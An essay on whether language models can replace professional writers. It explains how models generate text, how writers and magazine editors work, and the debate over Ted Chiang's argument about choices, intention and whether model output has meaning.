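# Can language models replace professional writers? Intention, editorial judgement and the evidence

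## What professional writers do, and three ways a machine could replace them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such models to draft emails, advertisements, news summaries and whole novels. People used to be paid for much of this work, and writers, philosophers, computer scientists and economists now argue over whether language models can replace professional writers.

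Some critics argue on principle that language models cannot replace professional writers. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang argues that writing consists of a very large number of choices, of which a person typing a short prompt makes only a few. Others answer that readers judge only the page in front of them. Still others argue on technical grounds that AI prose has faults, but that these come from training, which engineers can change. People on different sides often mean different things by "replace". To see how the meanings differ, it helps to know how a model produces text and what a writer's job consists of.

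### How a language model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains. Suppose only two words could follow "The kettle": "boiled", with a score of 2, and "sulked", with a score of 1. The model draws "sulked" about 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 38% at 2 and about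 12% at 0.5.

The scores depend on training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a "base model".

A base model only continues text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

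Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions with good answers. In preference fine-tuning, people say which of several answers they prefer, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The newest method rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as maths problems or coding tasks. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, so it strongly affects how an assistant's prose sounds. A computer can't check a short story the way it checks a sum, so training for good fiction has to rely on people's preferences or on another model's estimate of them.

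There are two main ways to get a particular kind of writing from a finished model. With in-context prompting, the user types instructions, perhaps adds some sample passages, and leaves the model itself unchanged. This works because next-token prediction is so general. A model given the start of a paragraph continues it, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that a model given an instruction or a question is likely to try to comply or answer. With fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a chosen set of texts, and its weights shift to fit them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tried both ways of imitating award-winning authors, first with instructions and examples, then by training ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Anyone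 making a claim about what "AI writing" can or can't do therefore needs to specify which method produced the writing.

A system that produces one token at a time can still work in several passes. Reasoning systems generate intermediate steps before they give an answer. AI agents combine a model with software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Such a system can generate an outline, a draft, a list of faults in the draft and then another draft. People disagree about whether this is revision in the sense that a writer revises.

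### What a professional writer does

A standard account of how people write is a 1981 paper by the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower and the psychologist John R. Hayes. They drew on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote, and described three processes. Planning is coming up with ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating is putting those ideas into words. Reviewing is evaluating the text and changing it.

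In Flower and Hayes's model, any of the processes involved in writing can interrupt any other, whereas teachers had often presented writing as a series of stages, with the plan first and the corrections last. A writer halfway through a sentence about a strike realises that she doesn't know whether the factory closed before or after it. She checks her notes and finds that the order of events ruins the paragraph she had planned next. Her goals have changed because of something she learned by writing. These shifts are hard to observe because, as Mikhaylovskiy (2026) points out in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, a pause in a keystroke log may accompany several different processes.

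Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. He added transcription (getting the words down) and motivation, and he removed planning and reviewing as separate processes because he saw both as specialised kinds of writing. Motivation is the more relevant addition for machines, since a language model produces nothing until a person or another program starts it.

Professional writers also have to find something to write about, sell their work and take responsibility for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, a US government profile of the occupation, lists choosing subjects, doing research, presenting drafts to editors and clients, and working with them to shape the material among the job's duties. It reports about 140,300 such jobs in the United States in 2025, with 65% of the writers self-employed. Editors hold another 105,000 jobs. Besides correcting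 and rewriting, according to the Bureau's *Editors*, they decide what to publish and whether there is enough evidence to publish it.

Suppose a freelance writer hears that a rural hospital has stopped delivering babies. She makes some calls and sends an editor at a monthly magazine a pitch, a short proposal for a feature. She has started work before anyone has agreed to pay for it, which is why the interviewer in Nieman Storyboard's *Jason Fagone on Landing “The Willy Wonka of Pot” in Grantland* (2017) asks Fagone, a veteran freelancer, how much reporting to do before pitching. The rest of this example follows the timetable in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Sample monthly magazine editorial process*. The writer gives the editor a week before sending a reminder. One to three senior editors then consider the proposal, and each may take a week or two. If they like it, she gets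 a contract and asks for a letter summarising the assignment.

Reporting and writing take anywhere from two weeks to more than a year. She interviews mothers, midwives and the hospital's finance director, and learns that the ward closed because it couldn't find staff. She had blamed money in her pitch, so she has to work out what the story is now. The senior editors then read her first draft, which can take a week or many months. They ask who told her that the ward was safe, and why the piece opens with the finance director. Revising takes about two weeks and editing another one or two, with more questions along the way. The senior editors read the edited version, and then it is cut to fit the layout. A fact-checker spends one to three weeks checking the names, numbers and quotations while proofs circulate. The magazine reaches newsstands four to six weeks after it ships. If the hospital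 then complains that a figure is wrong, the writer has to show from her notebooks where it came from.

If one editor reads at each stage and everyone keeps to the fastest times on the timetable, the process takes about thirteen weeks from the first reading of the proposal. Reporting and writing take two of those weeks.

A machine that drafts quickly speeds up only part of a writer's work. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) gives an example from scholarship. A researcher has forty hours for a paper's argument, and each serious version takes seven hours to produce and one to check against the evidence, so she can examine five versions. If a model cuts production to one hour, she can examine twenty. Even if drafting took no time, she could examine only forty, because she would still have to check each one. She could examine more if a machine also did the checking,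 but that would require editorial judgement, the ability to tell better writing from worse and to choose, cut and revise accordingly.

### Three meanings of "replace"

Fourie separates the quality of a manuscript from the capability of the person who wrote it, arguing that a reader has only the manuscript. Professional writing in general allows a similar distinction between output quality and the practice of writing. Output quality is how good a finished text is for its readers, whoever or whatever made it. The practice of writing is the whole activity of deciding what is worth saying, drafting, judging, revising, deciding when to stop and taking responsibility for the result.

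People who say that a machine could replace writers may mean any of three things, each of which could happen without the other two. They may mean that readers would accept its text in place of the writer's, which is a claim about quality. They may mean that clients would stop paying the writer, which depends on price, speed, law and habit as well as on how good the text is. Or they may mean that the machine would carry out the practice of writing itself.

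Readers can accept machine text without the machine replacing the writer. Thieme and Amell (2025), in *Generative AI and Sociorhetorical Views of Writing*, discuss interviews that Timothy Laquintano and Annette Vee conducted with professionals who use chatbots. These professionals prompted the model and then hid its contributions because they wanted to preserve a human voice. When this succeeds, readers accept some machine text, but a person still chose the subject, decided what to keep and got paid. Experiments can also show that readers like machine text without showing that a model can do the writer's whole job. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to compare excerpts of up to 450 words, which humans and models had written to the same detailed instructions. Their cost estimate leaves out the human effort of turning raw output into a publishable novel. A reader's preference for the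 model's excerpt is evidence about that excerpt, but the researchers had already decided what it should contain.

Clients can stop paying writers even if readers like a model's text less. An online shop that used to buy product descriptions from a freelancer may switch to a model because it is cheaper and few customers read past the second line. The descriptions get worse, but the shop saves money. An employee takes on part of the writer's job as a small extra chore, writing the prompts and glancing over the results. Because so many writers are self-employed, this kind of replacement often happens without a dismissal, when a client stops commissioning work.

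We can also imagine a machine that carries out the practice with no readers and no effect on anyone's income. For example, a developer might leave an agent running with a browser and no assignment. The agent chooses a subject, gathers material, drafts, discards, revises and stops. The essay is dull and nobody wants it. Many people do everything a novelist does without a reader or a contract, and we still consider them to be writing.

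The difficulty with this last case is accountability. A model has no career to damage, and a magazine that prints its mistake can't ask it to make amends. Human writers aren't always solely accountable for their work either. When a politician delivers a speechwriter's words, the politician takes the blame. Similarly, Thieme and Amell argue that a student who submits a machine's text under their own name supplies the intention behind it. So someone who thinks accountability is essential to writing could say that the agent did most of the practice and whoever published the essay did the rest, while someone who thinks it is a legal arrangement around the writing would say that the agent did all of it.

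### Kinds of professional writing

The answer may also depend on the kind of writing. For routine business copy, such as product descriptions, newsletters and press releases, the client usually supplies the subject and the facts, and readers want information and seldom care who wrote it. The client is paying mostly for the quality of the text, which often only has to be good enough. Someone still has to catch false claims, such as that a hand cream cures eczema.

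Readers of genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, know its conventions and often read many books a year. A model has plenty of examples from which to learn those conventions. But a novel has to stay coherent over hundreds of pages, and readers' opinion of the story matters more than it does for a press release. Many readers also follow particular authors, so a machine's novel has to compete with those authors' reputations as well as their books.

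Reported nonfiction depends on evidence gathered outside the text. Fourie argues that a language model cannot independently inspect an archive or interview a witness, and that fluent prose may hide a broken link between a claim and its evidence. The first claim is too strong for a model with tools, which can search a digitised archive and could email questions to a witness. It holds better for uncatalogued letters on paper, or for a witness who will talk only after several visits in person. Readers cannot easily judge reported work from the page, because an invented quotation can read just as well as a real one.

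Output quality and the practice of writing are hardest to separate in literary fiction and the personal essay. Some readers want the best sentences and don't mind where they come from. Others read partly to encounter another mind, and Fourie accepts that a reader may reasonably value an essay as an encounter with its author's own expression. Those readers could admire a story and then feel cheated on learning that a model produced it, even though the text is the same.

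The same person often does several of these jobs. Self-employed writers sell to advertising agencies as well as to magazines and book publishers, and a novelist may support herself by writing brochures between advances. If her clients start using a model to write the brochures, she may have to give up the novel too, even if no machine can write one that her readers would accept.

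## The argument that writing needs an author's choices

The best-known argument that a language model can't do a novelist's work comes from Chiang (2024). *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for The New Yorker, proposes as a generalisation that art results from making a lot of choices. A fiction writer makes one, consciously or not, about almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100. Chiang admits that this oversimplifies, but his point is that the program has to fill in the other 9,900.

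Chiang describes two ways a language model can make the choices its user leaves open. It can average the choices other writers have made, which he says amounts to making the least interesting choices possible and explains why much AI text is bland. Or, if the user asks, it can mimic a particular writer, which he says produces a derivative story.

Chiang thinks the sentences of a novel are a large part of its storytelling. In his view, people who believe that what counts is the hundred choices in the prompt, such as the premise, the characters and the ending, don't know the medium. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if you replaced every sentence with another that meant the same thing. He sees the same mistake in the strangers who sometimes offer novelists a great idea for a novel in exchange for half the proceeds, and who he thinks regard the sentences as a nuisance.

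In 2025 Chiang restated the argument in terms of intention. Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, quotes him telling an audience at TU Dresden that art is "a concentrated form of intention". He argued that generative AI dilutes intention because it turns small inputs into big outputs. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), a written interview that followed his talk at Princeton, he says that a writer's medium is sentences. He can't imagine a technology that would give anyone more control over them, and he thinks a pencil works about as well as a word processor.

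Taken together, these statements rest on four premises, and a person could accept some and reject others:

- Good fiction takes a very large number of choices, down to the single word.
- A person who prompts a model makes only a few of them.
- The model supplies the rest by averaging or imitation, and neither produces interesting work.
- Some of a work's value comes from who made it and how, and so isn't on the page at all.

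### Does art need many choices?

In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, a reply in The Atlantic, Wong (2024) gives counterexamples from art history. One Dada artist dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Tristan Tzara, Samuel Beckett and John Cage used chance to compose texts. The French art establishment once ridiculed Manet and Monet because their canvases took less work than academic realism. Wong concludes that an artist who makes fewer decisions doesn't necessarily have less vision.

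These cases show that a work doesn't need thousands of choices to count as art. They are weaker evidence that a short prompt could produce a good novel. A viewer takes in a collage of dropped paper at a glance, and it interests people partly because the pieces lie where they fell. Someone reading a thriller goes through 90,000 words and wants every chapter to work. So the number of choices may matter a great deal to how good a novel is, even though it isn't what makes something art.

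Chiang discusses Philip K. Dick, who threw coins and consulted the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, whenever he had to decide what happened next in *The Man in the High Castle*. Chiang doesn't object, because the I Ching prompted Dick to write but didn't write for him or make him faster. But Dick left some of the book's largest decisions to chance and made the small ones himself, while a person who prompts a chatbot makes the large decisions and leaves the small ones to the program. If choices at every scale matter, both have handed over something important. Chiang accepts Dick's method and rejects the chatbot user's because he thinks a writer is the person who writes the sentences. Someone who thinks a novel is mainly its plot and people will judge these methods differently, and would disagree with Chiang about the thriller with its sentences replaced.

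### The writer who directs a model

The critic Henry Oliver raises a different objection in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (2024). He points out that a model makes very different choices depending on the prompt, and that a person can prompt it repeatedly. He agrees that AI writes poor poetry, and finds this mysterious given how capable it is elsewhere, but he thinks Chiang has mistaken a new medium for a bad version of an old one.

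Chiang already allows for a version of this. The film director Bennett Miller used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to make pictures for a gallery show. He wrote detailed prompts, repeatedly told the program to revise the results, and generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at twenty. Chiang also imagines a program that would take 100,000 words of prompts and return a different 100,000 words, the novel the user had in mind. He says that user might deserve to be called its author. But he doesn't expect companies to build such a program, because people buy these products to get out far more than they put in.

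Chiang counts choices by the words in the prompt, but Miller did much of his work by rejecting images, and each rejection is a choice that adds no words. Suppose a novelist uses a model to write a 10,000-word story of a hundred paragraphs. For each paragraph, she reads ten versions, keeps one, and types a fifty-word note on what to change. She has typed 5,000 words, which is thousands of choices even by Chiang's count, and she has also rejected 900 versions and approved every sentence that remains. But she has read 100,000 words to get a story of 10,000, so she may not have saved any time. This supports Chiang's doubt that a mass-market product would work this way.

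He could still say that picking from a menu differs from making something. In Dresden he borrowed a principle from interface design that a good control has as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls, and that the user can predict what each operation will do. An aeroplane, for example, needs a more complicated control than a car. A short prompt is too coarse to control an image, and nobody can foresee exactly what it will produce. This is a fair criticism of people who only prompt, but it is weaker for prose than for painting, because a writer who dislikes a model's sentence can retype it with all the control that a pencil gives.

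Some experienced writers say they like working with models. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist with seven published books reports that AI made writing fun again. This account describes the experience of writing and doesn't address how good the resulting fiction is. It also doesn't support the view that machines can replace writers, since a writer is still doing the job in every such case.

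### What the model does with the other 9,900

Chiang compares a user who types a prompt and leaves to someone who enters a plot at a kiosk. Behind it, a librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the proper nouns and hands over the book. Chiang says the requester isn't the book's author, and it is hard to disagree. But the book might be superb, so the analogy leaves open how good the generated text is.

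The program makes choices in a thin sense whenever it draws a token. In a richer sense, choosing a word means preferring it for what it does in the story, and drawing "sulked" at random 27% of the time doesn't seem to meet that standard. Human drafting doesn't always seem to meet it either. Chiang counts unconscious choices, and Oliver observes that some pages come to writers without any conscious effort. A writer usually makes the richer kind of choice afterwards, when she reads a line and decides whether to keep it. A system that drafts, criticises and redrafts at least goes through similar steps, but experiments are needed to show how well it judges its own drafts.

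Chiang's word "average" is also loose. A model draws from the continuations that are likely after a particular prompt, rather than blending all essays on *Macbeth* into one, and a different prompt changes what is likely. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong by a professionally published writer, demonstrates this. A generic request for the themes of *Macbeth* produces something close to the centre of thousands of existing essays. A request for a story about a sentient vacuum cleaner, in a cross between the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft, produces a "soft electrical throat-clearing" from the hall closet. Good or not, the result isn't a copy of the typical story.

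One commenter on the essay accepts the demonstration but argues that an ingenious prompt produces interesting text for perhaps only a few times its own length. After that, a reader who knows the three authors recognises a cautious pastiche of them. This puts a rough figure on Chiang's ratio, but the commenter explains it differently. A base model produces common and rare things about as often as they appear in its training text. Post-training then rewards it for avoiding mistakes, and since mistakes are rare, it learns to avoid rare things in general, including strange ideas and unusual phrases. If that is right, engineers introduced the blandness and could remove some of it. The essayist answers that repeated rounds of criticism and revision could sustain originality for longer than one prompt does.

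The commenter also gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 what they called a lazy prompt. It picked four fantasy authors to blend and wrote a 9,500-word romance with a cat-girl heroine. Some of the images made no sense, such as sunlight in "long golden razors". One love interest had ink-stained fingers, a detail the commenter regularly got from other models on the same theme. The commenter still finished the story and judged it better than most amateur fan fiction. One reader's opinion of one story can't settle much, but Chiang's arithmetic alone wouldn't lead anyone to expect 9,500 readable words from so little input.

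Derivative writing can still be good. *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*, in The Common Reader, describes an experiment in which two-thirds of the writers with graduate training preferred a model's imitations of famous authors to their peers' attempts. The imitated authors were less impressed, and one objected to a piece of slang he had never heard in all his years as a Dominican abroad.

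*Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*, a reply to Chiang, makes the point that human writers also borrow heavily. Chiang's essay contains an answer. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry" before, but a sincere apology still has value. A story can be valuable in the same way, because a particular person is telling it. That is a good answer, but it changes the argument, which now depends on the fact that someone is speaking rather than on the dullness of the text.

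### Writing that isn't art

Chiang doesn't expect most articles, reports and emails to contain thousands of choices, but he thinks any writing that deserves a reader's attention takes effort from the person who wrote it, although effort doesn't guarantee that a text is worth reading. His example is a Google advertisement in which a father has a chatbot write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. The girl's own letter would have resembled countless others, but its value to the athlete would have come from the girl meaning it.

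He then makes an exception for text that "simply needs to exist", such as pages that attract views for advertising or satisfy a bureaucratic requirement. He says he can hardly blame people for automating it, though he expects the requirements to grow as the text becomes easier to produce. So his argument covers genre fiction, since the thriller is his example, but not the work of a freelancer who writes product descriptions. In Dresden he extended it to good work in any field, and said that someone writing an academic paper needs to have thought about every sentence.

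For reported nonfiction, the effort principle is more convincing than the one about choices. If a model had drafted the feature on the rural maternity ward from the freelancer's interview notes, readers would still have had good reason to trust it because of the effort behind it. They would have had no good reason to trust the same paragraphs if nobody had done the interviews.

Oliver doubts that anyone knows the principle to be true, since plenty of writing comes easily. But he also says that good writers need a lot of practice, so a page that took ten minutes may depend on twenty years of effort. Wong worries, on political grounds, that defending human work because it involves many decisions implies that rote work deserves less protection. Chiang doesn't draw that conclusion, and it doesn't follow from what he says, because a copywriter's lost income matters whether or not anyone would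 reread the copy.

### Judging the text alone

Chiang's claim that part of a work's value lies off the page has well-known opponents in literary theory. In *The Intentional Fallacy*, first published in 1946 and later reprinted in a book, the literary critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe C. Beardsley (1954) hold that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard of literary success. If a poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do; otherwise the critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never got into it. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, because one demands that it work.

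Wimsatt and Beardsley apply this to a stanza by John Donne about the harm and fear that the "moving of th'earth" brings. Another critic had read the phrase as a reference to the new astronomy, in which the earth circles the sun, because Donne was known to be interested in astronomy. They reply that the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, while the stanza describes something violent that people look back on. The words fit an earthquake, and Wimsatt and Beardsley give them more weight than what Donne is known to have read.

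Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that critics should not judge a poem by its author's plans. An editor who applied this to an unsigned story would ask only whether it worked. But Wimsatt and Beardsley took for granted that a designing mind causes a poem, saying that poems don't come about by accident and that the words come out of a head. Their argument therefore supports judging a machine's story by its text, but gives no reason to expect the story to be good. They also thought that practical messages, unlike poems, succeed only when the reader correctly infers the intention behind them. This is nearly the reverse of Chiang's view that art needs intention most and routine text can do without it.

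The French critic Roland Barthes (1967), in *The Death of the Author*, calls a text "a tissue of quotations" from countless parts of a culture. In his account, writers can only mix earlier writings, and they carry an immense dictionary in place of the passions and feelings people used to imagine in them. The quotations come together in the reader. This sounds like a description of a language model, but Barthes meant it to apply to everyone who writes, including Balzac. If he is right, recombining what others wrote is not a defect specific to machines. But he doesn't explain why some mixtures are worth reading and others aren't, which an editor needs to know.

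Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026) argue in *The question of AI authorship* that people could, in principle, learn to read machine text without looking for an intention. They draw on the novelist and theorist Umberto Eco, for whom each reader completes an "open" work from a particular point of view. Machine text may even be more open in this sense, because the reader has to supply the coherence. But people also find coherence in horoscopes, and a text deserves less credit when the reader supplies most of its coherence.

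The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* surveys several answers from intentionalists, philosophers who think that intention matters. E. D. Hirsch argued that the words alone often allow more than one reading, most clearly in irony. Many readers took Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* for a sincere attack on religious dissenters, and the only reason to call it ironic seems to be that Defoe meant it that way. Beardsley replied that an irony nobody could possibly detect isn't there. Noël Carroll compared reading to conversation, in which people try to grasp what the speaker means. His critics answered that a novel is more like a monologue.

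Hypothetical intentionalism, a compromise, holds that a work means whatever a well-informed audience would best guess its author intended. In one version, the audience imagines an author based on features of the work. A reader could interpret a machine's story this way and lose little. Actual intentionalists have a harder time, because a model's story may have no author like Defoe whose intention settles whether a passage is ironic, unless the person who typed the prompt had a view. Most of this dispute is about what texts mean, and whether unintended text means anything is a further question. Someone could think that Defoe's aims decide what his pamphlet means and still judge its prose from the text alone.

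Chiang bases his own argument about value on an imagined machine that makes a profoundly moving image every time someone presses a button. He doesn't believe that anyone could respond to each image with rapture, because they would know that another press would bring another one. He infers that value isn't solely in the object. The LessWrong essayist counters that a sunset over a lake can move people though nobody intended it.

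The button machine has no maker with something to express, but it can also produce endless pictures. Sunsets have no such maker either, and perhaps they remain moving because nobody can produce a thousand of them an hour. To establish that the lack of intention makes the machine's pictures less moving, Chiang would need to show that people would also be unmoved by a machine that produced one magnificent picture a year, and it isn't obvious that they would be.

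### Morals, suspense and conviction

In 2026, two writers tied the same concerns to faults that a reader can look for. In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, an essay for The Atlantic, the critic Adam Kirsch (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil. The model set it in a city called Vey, built around a giant underground clock whose keeper controls everyone's lives. When Kirsch asked for a more literary version, it lengthened the sentences and added temple squares. It declined to imitate Jane Austen exactly but offered a Regency style, and it added noble families, although Austen's heroines are mostly middle class.

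The style changed each time, but every version kept the lesson about how easily people surrender their freedom. When Kirsch asked simply for a story, he got one about a frog who solves a mystery by listening to everyone, and another about a lighthouse keeper who turns down a king's reward. However he prompted it, the model seemed to write stories meant to improve the reader. Kirsch thinks this happens because a model reproduces patterns in existing text, and people constantly tell each other to listen and be brave. He argues that a great writer can say something new by drawing on experience, which is richer than language, while a model has only language to draw on.

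Kirsch's observation is more precise than Chiang's "average" because it finds the sameness in the stories' morals, not in their sentences. His explanation is less secure, because he used an assistant that had been through post-training. Developers who reward a model for being helpful and inoffensive might well get one that ends its stories with good advice. He also quotes ChatGPT's statement that there is no experience of style "from the inside". If his account of the model is correct, that statement is just another likely continuation and not evidence about whether the model has such experience.

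*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by an engineering undergraduate in mainland China, is about whole books rather than short tales. The student sorts what a long novel does into eight layers, from the texture of sentences to the images readers remember years later, and attributes the failures of AI novels to six missing capabilities, two of which concern intention.

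The student calls one of them narrative intent, meaning that the writer keeps track of what the text is meant to do while writing it. To write an unreliable narrator, an author has to remember both what happened and what the narrator believes happened, and keep the difference consistent for hundreds of pages. In the student's reading, AI novels confuse the two. Passages meant to be suspenseful give away the answer halfway through, perhaps because it is easier to continue a text that already contains the relevant facts. When a minor character from chapter 3 returns in chapter 47, the model seems to be guessing again at who that person is.

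The other is conviction. A novelist expresses a judgement by choosing what is rewarded, punished and forgiven in the story, and Dostoevsky was willing to lose readers over his judgements. Post-training favours answers that most raters like, so the student suspects it discourages any firm stance. The result is fiction with profound-sounding speeches, redemptions that are too neat and revelations that come about three-quarters of the way through.

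The student labels all this as personal observation and the link to post-training as speculative. LongWriter, one of the studies cited, suggests a more mundane cause for some of the problems. Many of the models it tested struggled to write more than about 2,000 words, which it attributed to a shortage of long examples in the fine-tuning data. The 9,500-word cat-girl romance indicates that this limit has since risen considerably.

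Narrative intent also differs slightly from what Chiang means by intention, which is wanting to say something to someone. The student mostly means a working plan that controls the text, and grants that explicit planning or outside software might supply part of it. An engineer can give a program a file listing which facts the reader mustn't learn before chapter 30. It is much less clear what an engineer could add to make the program want to say something. The student ends by tracing all six failures to the lack of lived experience to write from.

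### What readers and editors would observe

If a story's quality depends on how many choices a person makes, then stories of the same length from the same model should improve as someone directs it more closely. An editor should also find the first page better than the tenth, because it is closer to the prompt. If a system that revised its own drafts did as well as one directed by a novelist, that would be evidence against the premise. To test the claim about small choices, someone could reword every sentence of a thriller without changing its meaning and compare how many readers finish each version.

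Averaging should be easier to notice across many submissions than in a single manuscript. An editor who reads one competent story about a lighthouse keeper has no reason to suspect anything, but an editor who finds thirty lighthouse keepers in two hundred submissions does. Whether readers notice imitation should depend on what they have already read. A copy would offer nothing new to people who know the original, but it might delight others.

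If a story's value lies partly outside the text, as Chiang claims, some readers should think less of it after learning how it was made, even though no word has changed. This doesn't imply that readers can or can't tell human from machine text when nobody labels it, so a reader who likes a story without knowing its source doesn't refute him. If the reader liked it just as much after learning the source, that would be some evidence against him. Chiang predicts no such disappointment for press releases and product pages, which an editor would only check for errors.

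If Kirsch is right, the moral he describes should appear whatever style the user requests. Finding it in a base model's stories too would favour his explanation, but if it is weaker there, post-training is the more likely cause. Testing the student's predictions requires reading whole novels, because leaked secrets and characters who forget who they were can't appear in a 450-word excerpt. A model could therefore win every comparison of short passages and still fail in the ways the student describes. An editor would have to read a whole novel that a model wrote without a plan, and then another written with one, to learn whether the lack of a plan caused these failures.

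## Whether text without an author's intention has meaning

The dispute over Defoe's pamphlet concerns what a text means when its author had something in mind. A language model may have nothing in mind, and some critics and philosophers conclude that its output means nothing. If they are right, a chatbot's story is a string of marks that looks like a story, and an editor who praises its subtlety is seeing something that isn't there, as people see faces in clouds.

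### A poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels use a thought experiment to argue that meaning requires an author's intention. *Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021) retells it. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of William Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Another wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker can only conclude that some agent wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or that erosion produced them by accident. Knapp and Michaels hold that if the lines are an accident, they only resemble words and there is nothing to interpret.

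The two critics conclude that a text's meaning is its author's intention, so nobody can find the meaning first and then ask whether the author intended it. Unlike Wimsatt and Beardsley, they think readers can't ignore intention, because anyone who reads marks as language already assumes that somebody meant something by them. The University of Chicago Press later published the essay as a book, *Against Theory*, with seven responses and the pair's replies.

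The essay also discusses computers. Knapp and Michaels write that "there is no such thing as intentionless language", so the only real issue is whether computers can have intentions, and they leave that to empirical inquiry. In 2021, Siraganian thought the answer still seemed to be no. If the wave poem example works, it shows that chatbots' text has meaning only if chatbots have intentions, which isn't enough on its own to show that the text is meaningless.

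The literary theorist Toril Moi doubts that the example of the poem in the sand works. She says that anyone who reads English sees words there at once and can't choose to see them as mere marks again. Siraganian replies that by reading the lines, Moi has already treated them as intended. Another critic, Stanley Fish, gives the example of a rock that seems to have "help" carved into it. He says that once you learn that erosion made the marks, you lose interest in interpreting them. That is true of the rock, because you wanted to know whether someone was in trouble, but it is less obviously true of the poem. The walker could learn that the tides made the lines and still notice that the woman seems beyond the reach of time in the first stanza and is dead in the second.

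Critics still argue about whether a text needs an author's intention to have meaning. Bewes's *What if?*, a reply to an essay that Michaels published in December 2025, accepts that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but denies that they determine it. One of its examples is Toni Morrison's reading of Poe, Cather and Hemingway, which finds the history of African Americans in their work regardless of what they intended. This is good evidence that a work can mean more than its author intended, but it doesn't settle whether a text with no author has meaning, since all three writers meant something by their work.

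A chatbot also differs from a wave that happens to form lines by Wordsworth, because the wave has no connection with English, while the chatbot's output depends on a vast number of sentences that people wrote and meant. Philosophers disagree over whether this connection is enough to give the output meaning.

Suppose a user asks a model for a detective story about a man beaten to death in an old house, where something has been flapping about in the roof. Chapter nine begins, "The bat was still in the attic." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", so the line could be about the animal or the possible murder weapon. For Knapp and Michaels, it is about one or the other only if something capable of intentions produced it. If the model isn't capable of them and nobody else meant the line, then on their view it isn't a sentence.

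### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models don't qualify. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models lack the intentions and attitudes that this requires.
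3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

The relevant intentions are mainly communicative intentions, in which a speaker aims to have an audience recognise what the speaker means. To show that meaning depends on them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says that a bat is stuck there. She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the sports equipment, so they take her to be saying something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helped to determine the meaning, even though another interpretation was much more natural for her listeners.

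Most words in a novel are less plainly ambiguous than "bat", but their meanings also depend on convention, because no sound or mark means anything by itself. Conventions vary from place to place, so "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. A speaker therefore needs beliefs about what her words mean and a wish to say something with them, though she doesn't have to be aware of either. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and a word for it, and that a thought containing the concept leads her to speak.

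Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has even this much. Software gives each token a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. Developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in it seems to mark its numbers as standing for language. On their account, any beliefs the model has are about which tokens occur together, and any aim it has is to predict the missing token.

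The point about numbers is the weakest part of this argument. The two senses of "bat" do look alike when they enter the model, but its later layers represent each occurrence differently according to the words around it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of "racket". Training pushes some occurrences towards words such as "tennis" and "serve" and others towards "din" and "banging", until the model represents the two senses differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that two different patterns of numbers are only patterns, and that something has to make one of them stand for a flying mammal.

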